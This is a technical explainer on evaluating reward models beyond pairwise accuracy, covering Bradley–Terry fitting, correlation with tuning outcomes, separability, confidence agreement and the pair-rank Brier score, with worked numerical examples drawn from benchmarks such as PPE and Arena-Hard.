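# Evaluation metrics for reward models beyond pairwise accuracy

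## Reward models, pairwise accuracy and what it leaves out

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score that stands in for human judgment. A higher score should mean that people would like the answer better or that it is closer to correct. Developers use reward models to tune language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

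Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Measuring this takes far less compute than tuning a policy with the reward model and judging the outcome. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that tuning one model of 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days. Pairwise accuracy, like any alternative measure, is therefore useful to the extent that it predicts the outcome of tuning.

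### Fitting scores to human choices

To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. To make the reward model, the team took a copy of a language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the model to output a single number.

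Turning choices into scores takes a rule that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing

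$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. A pair in the right order with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss. The same gap in the wrong order adds 2.13.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result. This means raw scores can't be compared across prompts, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) points out. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. Within a prompt, the gap between two scores is the log odds that a rater would choose one answer over the other.

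### Three uses of the scores

Best-of-N and DPO use only the order of the scores. Policy gradient also uses their size.

In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred, or taking their exponentials, does not change which answer is chosen. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives its results on best-of-N from the ranking alone, so they hold under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used this way can still work when its probabilities are badly wrong.

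DPO, or direct preference optimization, tunes the policy on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to do without a separate reward model. Their loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the score replaced by a quantity computed from the policy:

$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

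The terms $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and its starting version give to an answer, and $\beta$ sets how close the policy must stay to that starting version. Developers can use a reward model instead of people to label the pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, scored 16 answers to each prompt, took the top one as "chosen" and drew the "rejected" one from a random rank. The pairs used to train the policy showed which answer scored higher, but not the size of the scores.

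Policy gradient is reinforcement learning proper, and PPO, RLOO and GRPO are versions of it. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage, which is its score minus the average score. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 1, 2 and 6. The average is 3, so training makes the middle answer less likely. If a second reward model scores the same answers 1, 5 and 6, the average is 4, and training makes the middle answer more likely. Both reward models rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same pairwise accuracy on them, even though they train the policy in opposite directions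 on the middle answer.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This removes the overall scale of the scores but keeps their relative spacing. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.16 for both reward models, and the middle answer's advantage is −0.46 with one and +0.46 with the other.

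### Pairwise accuracy

For $n$ labelled pairs, pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Random guessing gives 50%. Benchmarks vary the recipe a little. Frick and colleagues leave out comparisons that the rater called a tie. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly set one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

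In this invented example, five raters judge each of five pairs of answers, and two reward models score the answers. The last two columns give each model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other.

| Pair | Raters for the preferred answer | Gap, model A | Gap, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | +1.7 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
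| 5 | 4 of 5 | +1.8 | +0.3 |

Each model orders four of the five pairs correctly, so each has an accuracy of 80%. Model A's only error is a near-tie on a question that split the raters. In its only error, Model B gives a 95% probability to an answer that all five raters rejected. In the pairs it orders correctly, Model B scores the two answers almost the same.

Pairwise accuracy leaves out the size of the gap between two answers' scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on ranking, while policy gradient also needs the scores of the policy's likely answers to spread out (their term is reward variance). Malik and colleagues account for gap size in one part of their benchmark, which asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether right answers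 beat wrong ones by more than the right answers' scores differ from each other.

Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, however uncertain its label. Pair 4 counts as much as pair 1, although two raters in five would have labelled pair 4 the other way. Some datasets record this uncertainty. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and their agreement on direction and strength had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curators then dropped pairs whose average preference was close to zero, which removes noise but also the hard cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead keeps the disagreement, using four public datasets with several judgments per pair to build labels such as "60% for the first answer".

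Raters can disagree about a pair without any of them making a mistake. They may read an ambiguous prompt differently or hold different values, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters had no preference until they were asked for one. A reward model that disagrees with the label on such a pair has therefore not clearly made an error.

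Accuracy also pools all pairs, regardless of which language model wrote each answer. The human-preference test of Frick and colleagues has 16,038 pairs of answers written by 20 language models. The pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. If a reward model's errors all favor one long-winded language model, it will rank that model too high among the 20. Another reward model with the same accuracy, but with errors scattered evenly, may get the whole ranking right.

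Pairwise accuracy also gives full weight to pairs of answers that the policy would almost never write. During policy gradient training, the reward model scores only what the current policy produces, while benchmark answers mostly come from other language models. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on benchmark answers can be a misleading guide to accuracy on the policy's own. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, for a simplified policy and a single prompt. If a reward model is wrong only about answers that the starting policy is very unlikely to write, tuning ends up close to where the true reward would have taken it. The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on, because the probability that counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially with training time.

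### The ceiling set by disagreement

Labelers disagree with one another, so no reward model can match every human label. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Labelers who produced none of that data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The reward models agreed with the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and with new labelers 69.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that, on news summaries, their larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

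These reward models may still have had room to improve, because a model that always sides with the majority can match a randomly chosen rater more often than two randomly chosen raters match each other. If every pair splits the raters 84 to 16, two raters agree about 73% of the time, but the majority's choice matches a rater 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, two raters again agree about 73% of the time, but no model can do better than 73%. InstructGPT's agreement figure therefore implies a ceiling between 73% and 84%, which means its reward model was between zero and about eleven points below the ceiling. Collecting several votes on each pair would narrow this range.

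The ceiling also varies by task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following with four human judgments per pair, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task types, so an accuracy of 70% can be poor on one benchmark and excellent on another. A low ceiling narrows the gaps between scores. In the human-preference test of Frick and colleagues, the best entry, a combination of several language models acting as judges, reached 68.6%. Where a program can check the answer, as with code and its unit tests, rater disagreement does not limit accuracy.

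### Testing a metric against tuning results

To test whether a metric predicts tuning results, researchers compute it for several reward models and tune the same starting policy once with each, keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. They then measure the quality of the resulting policies and correlate it with the metric. Each reward model provides only one data point, so the evidence that a benchmark predicts tuning results may consist of ten or twenty points, even if the benchmark contains thousands of pairs.

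Malik and colleagues compared benchmark scores with downstream results under both best-of-N and PPO. Best-of-N takes less compute because it doesn't require training a policy, so they could test 113 reward models, each picking from 16 answers per prompt. The correlation between benchmark score and average downstream result was 0.87. With PPO they could test only 17 reward models, and the benchmark did little more than separate poor ones from decent ones. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they were trained from a different base model from the policy. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO training. Such results also depend on the range of reward models tested, since a set that includes some very bad ones will usually show a higher correlation than a set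 of uniformly good ones.

Researchers use three correlation coefficients, each ranging from −1 to 1. Suppose four reward models have accuracies of 60, 62, 64 and 74, and the policies tuned with them score 50, 54, 52 and 56.

- Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Here it is 0.83.
- Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. The downstream ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, which gives 0.80.
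- Kendall correlation counts pairs of reward models. Five of the six pairs come in the same order on both lists and one does not, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

If the last policy had scored 80 instead of 56, Pearson would rise to 0.97, while Spearman and Kendall would not change. One extreme reward model can be enough to produce a high Pearson correlation. Kendall also tends to be lower than Spearman on the same data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.75, a Spearman of 0.75 and a Kendall of 0.66 for one best-of-N experiment. A Kendall figure from one paper is therefore not comparable with a Pearson figure from another.

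Any of these numbers could have been different with other data, and the bootstrap is a common way to estimate how much. It draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The score is recomputed on a few thousand such samples, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the five pairs above, with four correct, the bootstrap interval for accuracy runs from 40% to 100%. With 1,000 pairs and the same 80% accuracy, it runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. For a correlation across reward models, the bootstrap resamples the reward models. There are rarely many of them, so the interval can be wide. By the standard textbook approximation, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 from nine reward models has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

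Research on reward models uses correlation both to score the models and to test the metrics that score them. Frick and colleagues have each reward model rank the 20 language models from Chatbot Arena, then use Spearman correlation to compare that ranking with the one from human votes. Athene-RM-70B scores 0.93, which measures how well it ranks existing language models, not how well a policy tuned with it performs. They then use Pearson correlation to test how well each metric, including the Spearman one, predicts human votes on the tuned policies. A reward model could therefore score 0.93 even if the Spearman metric predicted nothing about tuning.

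## Separability, confidence agreement and other scores based on ranking language models

Pairwise accuracy does not show whether a reward model's errors keep favoring the same few language models. Several measures test for this by comparing the reward model's ranking of language models with the human one. Two of them, separability and confidence agreement, also account for how certain each ranking is. Researchers first used both to compare benchmarks and later applied them to reward models.

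### From battles to a ranking with intervals

The human-preference test in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, consists of battles, each with a prompt, two answers by different language models, and a human vote. The test covers 20 language models, which form 190 pairs. Each pair meets in about 84 battles on average, and each model appears in about 1,600.

The computation has four steps.

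1. The reward model scores both answers in every battle, and the answer with the higher score wins. The human votes play no part here.
2. For each pair of language models, researchers count the share of battles that each one wins. These shares fill a 20-by-20 table, the win-rate matrix.
3. They reduce the battles to one score per language model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model again, this time with language models as the competing items instead of answers. Sorting the scores gives the ranking.
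4. They bootstrap the battles to get a 95% interval for each language model's score. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, used 100 rounds.

Running steps 2 to 4 on the human votes gives a human matrix, ranking and set of intervals to compare against.

A reward model's scores can carry a different constant for every prompt, so a language model's average raw score partly depends on which prompts it happened to get. The choice between averaging scores and converting them to wins can matter even for judges that score on a fixed scale. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, had language models act as judges and rank 18 others. When Llama-3.1-70B graded answers one at a time on prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, converting its grades to wins and fitting a Bradley–Terry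 model gave a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the Chatbot Arena ranking, while averaging the same grades gave 0.56. But with Mixtral-8x7B as the judge on a different set of prompts, averaging gave 0.67 and the Bradley–Terry model gave 0.27. When the judge gave plain win-or-lose verdicts, fitting a Bradley–Terry model instead of just counting wins made almost no difference.

The intervals from step 4 cover only the uncertainty about which battles ended up in the sample. If a reward model is biased, the same bias is present in every resample, so it does not widen the interval. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* gives evidence of this problem for GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4 as judges. It computes a set of plausible ranks for each language model being ranked. Sets based on the judges alone were less likely to contain the true human ranking than sets from a method that corrects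 the judges with some human comparisons.

### Correlation with the human ranking

The simplest comparison is a rank correlation, either Kendall, which counts pairs in the right and wrong order, or Spearman. When neither ranking has ties, Spearman depends only on how far each language model is out of place:

$$\text{Spearman} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of language models, and $d_i$ is the difference between language model $i$'s rank under the reward model and its rank under human votes. Athene-RM-70B has a Spearman score of 0.93 on PPE. Its Kendall score is 0.82, which means it puts 17 of the 190 pairs of language models in the wrong order.

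Spearman correlation penalizes small displacements very little. If a reward model ranks 20 language models and swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, it gets all ten of those neighboring pairs wrong, yet its Spearman correlation is still 0.985. Kendall correlation falls further, to 0.89. These errors are acceptable to someone who only wants to tell strong language models from weak ones, but not to someone choosing between two similar models, because they are all in the close comparisons.

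Both coefficients also discard the margins. A language model ranks one place above its neighbor whether it wins 51% or 70% of their comparisons. Row-wise Pearson correlation keeps the margins. Each row of the win-rate matrix lists one language model's win rates against the other 19. Frick and colleagues correlate each row of the reward model's matrix with the matching row of the human matrix. A single score then summarizes the 20 correlations, most naturally as their average. A high score means that language models tend to have their higher and lower win rates against the same opponents under the reward model as under the human voters.

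Pearson correlation ignores the average level of a row. If a reward model adds ten percentage points to a language model's win rate against every opponent, the correlation for that language model's row does not change. The bias affects only one of the 19 entries in each of the other rows. Row-wise Pearson is therefore a fairly weak test for favoritism toward a single language model, though it does better when the bias affects many language models by different amounts.

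### Why Arena-Hard introduced two more measures

Separability and confidence agreement come from work on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that the team behind Chatbot Arena released in April 2024. A strong language model acts as judge and compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314. Developers use benchmarks like this as a cheap substitute for human votes, often to choose between checkpoints from the same training run. These checkpoints differ little, so developers need to know whether a difference in score is real or noise, which they can't learn from a correlation with the human ranking.

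The two measures start from the same test. A ranking *separates* two language models if their 95% intervals do not overlap. For language models $i$ and $j$, let $r_{ij}$ be +1 if the reward model's intervals put $i$ clearly above $j$, −1 if they put it clearly below, and 0 if they overlap. Let $h_{ij}$ be the same for the human intervals. Then

$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} |r_{ij}|, \qquad \text{confidence agreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i<j} h_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

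where $N$ is the number of pairs. Separability is the share of pairs that the reward model separates, and it makes no use of human votes. Confidence agreement adds 1 for each pair that both rankings separate in the same order, subtracts 1 for each pair that they separate in opposite orders, and adds 0 if either ranking leaves the pair unseparated. The value of $M$ turns out to be less obvious than it looks.

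Requiring non-overlapping intervals is a strict test. If two scores are independent and equally uncertain, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by about 3.9 standard errors, while a difference of about 2.8 is enough for significance at the conventional 5% level. Two equally good language models would therefore look separate by chance in well under 1% of cases.

"Separability" also has meanings unrelated to confidence intervals. In machine learning, it often means that a straight line or plane can divide two classes of data. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for an axiom from voting theory that if one language model outranks another on each of two sets of prompts, it must also do so on the two sets combined.

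Li and colleagues used the measures to compare their benchmark with two older ones, MT-Bench and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0. The comparison covered 20 language models and used the English votes on Chatbot Arena as the reference.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
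| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

The three benchmarks have nearly the same Spearman correlation. However, MT-Bench has only 160 prompts per language model, so its confidence intervals are wide and it separates just 43 of the 190 pairs. (The paper's running text gives MT-Bench's confidence agreement as 22.6%, which is its separability.) A developer comparing two MT-Bench scores would usually have no good grounds for believing the difference, even though the ranking as a whole is roughly right. Kendall correlation reflects part of the gap between benchmarks, since MT-Bench reverses 34 pairs and Arena-Hard-Auto reverses 19, but it doesn't show which orderings to trust.

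### A worked example

Suppose human votes and a reward model each rank four language models. The human scores are on the Chatbot Arena scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. The reward model's scores are win rates against a common opponent. The two scales don't need to match, because the measures depend only on which intervals overlap.

| Language model | Human interval | Reward model interval |
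|---|---|---|
| A | 1200–1220 | 0.55–0.59 |
| B | 1170–1190 | 0.62–0.66 |
| C | 1165–1185 | 0.53–0.57 |
| D | 1100–1120 | 0.40–0.44 |

If humans rank four language models A, B, C, D and the reward model ranks them B, A, C, D, the Spearman correlation is 0.8 and the Kendall correlation is 0.67.

The other two measures need a look at each pair.

| Pair | Higher by human votes | Higher by the reward model | Points |
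|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | −1 |
| A and C | A | intervals overlap | 0 |
| A and D | A | A | +1 |
| B and C | intervals overlap | B | 0 |
| B and D | B | B | +1 |
| C and D | C | C | +1 |

The reward model separates five of the six pairs, so its separability is 5/6, or 83%. The points add up to 2, which gives a confidence agreement of 33% when divided by all six pairs, or 40% when divided by the five pairs that the human votes separate.

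Confidence agreement is much lower than the correlations here because the reward model is confident about the one pair it reverses, A and B. If its intervals for A and B had overlapped, the points would add up to 3, while Spearman and Kendall would stay the same. Humans can't tell B and C apart, but the reward model places B well above C. Confidence agreement doesn't penalize the model's confidence about such close pairs, even though it may well be unjustified. It also treats a narrow overlap the same as a complete one. The Brier score is finer-grained because it uses probabilities instead of a yes-or-no test.

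This example of row-wise Pearson uses A's row and the midpoints of the intervals. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the human scores imply that A beats B, C and D in 54%, 55% and 64% of battles, while the reward model's scores imply 43%, 52% and 65%. The correlation between the two rows is 0.95, even though A wins most of its battles against B in the human row and loses most of them in the reward model's row.

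### Which pairs count

Li and colleagues define confidence agreement as the average across all pairs of language models, so it can never exceed separability. A pair can add a point only if the reward model (or benchmark) separates it, and both measures are divided by the total number of pairs.

Yet some published values of confidence agreement exceed separability. In the comparison above, Arena-Hard-Auto has a confidence agreement of 90.9% and a separability of 87.4%. MT-Bench would need a total of about 50 points over 190 pairs to reach its confidence agreement of 26.6%, but it separates only 43 pairs. On PPE, the best combination of language-model judges has a confidence agreement of 96.2% and a separability of 84.2%.

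An earlier definition resolves the conflict. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the blog post that launched Arena-Hard, applies the rule only to a pair "which B can separate with confidence", where B is the reference ranking. The average then excludes pairs that the human votes don't separate with confidence, which makes $M$ smaller than $N$.

The PPE scores fit this version. Each confidence agreement score is a whole number of points divided by $M$, so $M$ can be inferred from the published decimals. The top score of 96.21% equals 127/132, and no other denominator up to 190 gives that figure. All the other overall scores are also multiples of 1/132, including the lowest, 35.61% (47/132). Because the same denominator works for every reward model, it must depend on the human votes and not on the reward model. It is also smaller for subsets of the battles, as expected,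 because fewer votes make the human intervals wider and leave fewer pairs separate. The scores on 4,583 instruction-following prompts fit a denominator of 103, and those on 2,564 math prompts fit 71. The paper does not state the denominator, so it is still an inference from the published scores that the 132 pairs are the ones the human votes separate.

Changing the denominator does not affect how reward models rank on the same test, because it multiplies every score by the same factor, but it does change what a score means. Athene-RM-70B's 93.9% would be 65.3% over all 190 pairs, and the highest possible score would be 69.5%. Comparisons across tests are riskier, since each test may have its own set of separable pairs. The two denominators are equal only when the human votes separate every pair. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues,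 2024) compares ten language models, and Chatbot Arena separates all 45 pairs. The number of confident mistakes can then be worked out from a benchmark's score and the number of pairs it separates. The paper's own benchmark separated 38 pairs and scored 38 points, so every confident ordering was right. Arena-Hard separated 36 and scored 34, which means one confident reversal, and AlpacaEval separated 33 and scored 29, which means two.

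The smaller denominator also makes MT-Bench look better. In the same comparison, the Chatbot Arena votes separate 85.8% of the pairs, or 163, so MT-Bench's confidence agreement of 26.6% is about 43 points. MT-Bench must therefore have ordered nearly all the pairs it separated as the human votes did. Its confidence agreement is low because its intervals are wide, and more prompts might have been enough to raise it.

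Both versions give a comparison between the best and worst of 20 language models as much weight as one between two closely matched models, and a typical set has plenty of easy comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore computed Kendall's coefficient only on pairs that human votes separate but whose Arena ratings are close. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval prompts, the coefficient fell by about 25 points, on a scale of 100, when the models in each pair were no more than about 40 rating points apart. Almost every judge they tried did much worse on close pairs.

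### Separability without accuracy

Separability measures only consistency, so a scorer that always prefers the answer with more exclamation marks would separate language models very well if the models differed in how many they used.

PPE includes a real example, a baseline that simply prefers the longer answer. The table compares it with a judge and two reward models.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman |
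|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 84.7% | 93.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o as judge (AlpacaEval instructions) | 67.1% | 76.3% | 90.9% | 0.93 |
| Longer answer wins | 59.8% | 76.3% | 35.6% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 69.5% | 87.9% | 0.95 |

The length-only scorer and GPT-4o each separate 145 of 190 pairs, but their confidence agreement differs by 55 percentage points. If the denominator is 132, the length-only scorer confidently reversed between 20 and 42 of the pairs that human votes separate, while GPT-4o reversed at most six.

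Ranking-based measures expose the length-only scorer much better than pairwise accuracy does. People on Chatbot Arena chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, so this scorer has higher pairwise accuracy than five of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested. But it comes last on confidence agreement and Spearman correlation. This is the strongest argument for ranking-based measures, because it shows that they can catch a bias that matches most individual votes.

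Frick and colleagues also report scores for the battles in which the shorter answer won. On these battles the length-only scorer is wrong almost by definition, and its accuracy is 6.1%. It still separates 100 of the 190 model pairs, a separability of 52.6%, but its confidence agreement is −75.4%. The published scores for this subset are consistent with dividing the total points by 114. That makes the scorer's total −86, so at least 86 of its 100 confident orderings contradict the human ordering.

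These battles are a hard test for any scorer, and not an entirely fair one, because selecting battles by their outcome also changes the human ranking. A language model can win in this subset only by giving the shorter response. Athene-RM-70B has a confidence agreement of only 36.0% on these battles. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores highest, at 62.3%, though its accuracy on all battles is slightly below that of the length-only scorer. The subset is useful for detecting reliance on length, but its human ranking is a poor guide to which language models people like best.

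The Arena-Hard experiments show the same pattern with less extreme judges. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, separability fell from 87.4% to 83.7% and confidence agreement from 90.9% to 66.7%. Li and colleagues also compared 250 carefully selected prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with 250 random ones. Separability was 86.7% for the selected prompts and 75.6% for the random ones, but confidence agreement was 88.6% for the selected prompts and only 36.4% for the random ones.

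A style preference can move a language model a long way up such a ranking. When LMSYS instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 23.2 to 29.9 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude 3 Opus. The second increase put it above a version of GPT-4 that Claude had scored at 30.6. Some of the gain may be deserved, since a more detailed answer can be more helpful, and people also tend to vote for longer answers. To separate the effect of style from that of quality, Li and colleagues added answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model as separate terms. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this adjustment, but did not raise it with the adjustment.

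Separability also depends heavily on the amount of data. Athene-RM-70B separates 84.7% of the pairs on all 16,038 battles, 76.8% on the 5,195 with hard prompts and 67.4% on the 2,564 with math prompts, while its accuracy hardly changes (66.6%, 66.4% and 68.6%). The drop in separability is about what wider intervals alone would produce, so separability scores are comparable only between reward models tested on the same battles. Even then, a higher score is not always better. If human votes separate 132 pairs, Athene-RM-70B separates at least 29 that they do not. Separability does not show whether the model is picking up small differences that the votes are too noisy to reveal or adding preferences of its own.

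### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in the last row of the table, has the lowest accuracy of all the reward models in PPE but one of the highest Spearman correlations. It agrees with the voters on only 57% of individual battles, yet it puts only 15 of the 190 pairs of language models in the wrong order. The length-only scorer agrees with the voters on more battles but puts 67 pairs in the wrong order.

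This is possible because random errors cancel in a ranking. Suppose language model A truly wins 60% of its battles against B, and the reward model gets each battle wrong with probability $e$, whichever answer should have won. A keeps a share $1-e$ of its own wins and gains a share $e$ of B's:

$$0.6(1-e) + 0.4e = 0.5 + 0.1(1-2e)$$

The result is above one half whenever $e$ is below one half. With errors in 30% of the battles, A still wins 54%. For any true win rate, random errors at a rate below one half multiply its distance from 50% by $1-2e$ and leave it on the same side of 50%. If every pair meets equally often, all the average win rates move toward 50% by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar result for ordinary benchmarks, where adding random labels to a test changes the systems' accuracy but preserves their order.

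Random errors do increase the uncertainty relative to the differences between language models. At an error rate of $e = 0.3$, the gaps between models shrink to 40% of their true size, and establishing them with the same confidence takes about six times as many battles. As random errors increase, a reward model's separability therefore falls well before its rank correlation does.

If every mistake in the same matchup instead goes against A, A's measured win rate is 60% minus the share of battles with a mistake. Errors in just over 10% of the battles are enough to put B ahead, and more data only makes the wrong order look more certain. A reward model that is right in 89% of these battles can therefore get the order wrong, while one that is right in only 60% of them can get it right if its errors are not one-sided.

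However, random errors alone cannot explain the results of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. If it flipped 43% of the human votes at random, every gap would shrink to about 13% of its size, and hardly any pairs would remain separate. But it separates 132 pairs, as many as the human votes appear to. Its choices must depend on something that the answers of stronger language models have in common, even if they often differ from the voter's in individual battles.

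A scorer can rank language models perfectly and still be useless for tuning. Suppose it identifies which language model wrote each answer and always picks the one from the stronger model. Its ranking would have Spearman and Kendall correlations of 1, but if the stronger model wins 60% of the human votes in a typical pair, its accuracy would be 60%. During tuning, all the answers come from the same policy, so the scorer would have no basis for preferring one to another.

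Real judges show milder versions of this split. Gao and colleagues ranked a group of language-model judges in two ways, using the same prompts, answers and human labels from the AlpacaFarm dataset. One ranking was based on how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred, and the other on how well the judge's overall ranking of language models matched the human one. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, so a judge's accuracy on single answers was an unreliable guide to how well it ranked language models.

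In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the web summary of their benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit tasks that compare individual answers, such as training, and that Spearman correlation may suit ranking language models. Their tuning experiment supports the first suggestion, since accuracy predicted the results better than any of the ranking-based measures.

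## Brier score and calibration

Li and colleagues proposed the pair-rank Brier score alongside separability and confidence agreement. It replaces the overlap test with a probability. A Brier score also works on single pairs of answers, where it measures whether the gaps between a reward model's scores are the right size.

### Scoring the confidence of a ranking

The probability comes from the bootstrap. Every resample of the battles gives each language model a new score, and the share of resamples in which language model $i$ beats $j$ estimates the probability $p_{ij}$ that $i$ is better. The pair-rank Brier score is the mean squared gap between these probabilities and the human ranking:

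$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} (p_{ij} - o_{ij})^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $o_{ij}$ is 1 if human votes put $i$ above $j$ and 0 if they put $i$ below $j$. Lower scores are better. Giving every pair a probability of 0.5 results in a score of 0.25.

Suppose two reward models both rank language model A above B, one with a probability of 0.60 and the other with 0.90.

| Probability that A is better | Penalty if humans prefer A | Penalty if humans prefer B |
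|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Suppose two reward models both rank response A above response B, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.9. Compared with the first model, the second has a Brier score 0.15 lower (better) if the ranking is right and 0.45 higher if it is wrong. The higher confidence therefore improves the average score only if such predictions are right more than 75% of the time. Spearman and Kendall correlations are the same for both models because both rank A first.

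The scores that Li and colleagues report for three benchmarks show how much confidence matters. The middle column follows from each benchmark's Kendall correlation.

| Benchmark | Pairs in the wrong order | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 10% | 0.069 |
| MT-Bench | 18% | 0.09 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 11% | 0.11 |

If every probability were 0 or 1, the Brier score would equal the share of pairs in the wrong order. AlpacaEval's Brier score is about equal to its share of wrongly ordered pairs, so its probabilities added almost nothing useful to its ranking. MT-Bench puts more pairs in the wrong order than AlpacaEval but has a better Brier score, because most of its errors were low-confidence. Its wide intervals improved its Brier score, though they greatly reduced its separability and confidence agreement.

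The pair-rank Brier score treats the human order as certain even for pairs that the human votes can't separate. With enough battles, every probability also moves to 0 or 1, even if the reward model is biased, and the score then carries the same information as Kendall correlation. In the tuning experiment by Frick and colleagues, accuracy outperformed ranking-based measures, including the pair-rank Brier score.

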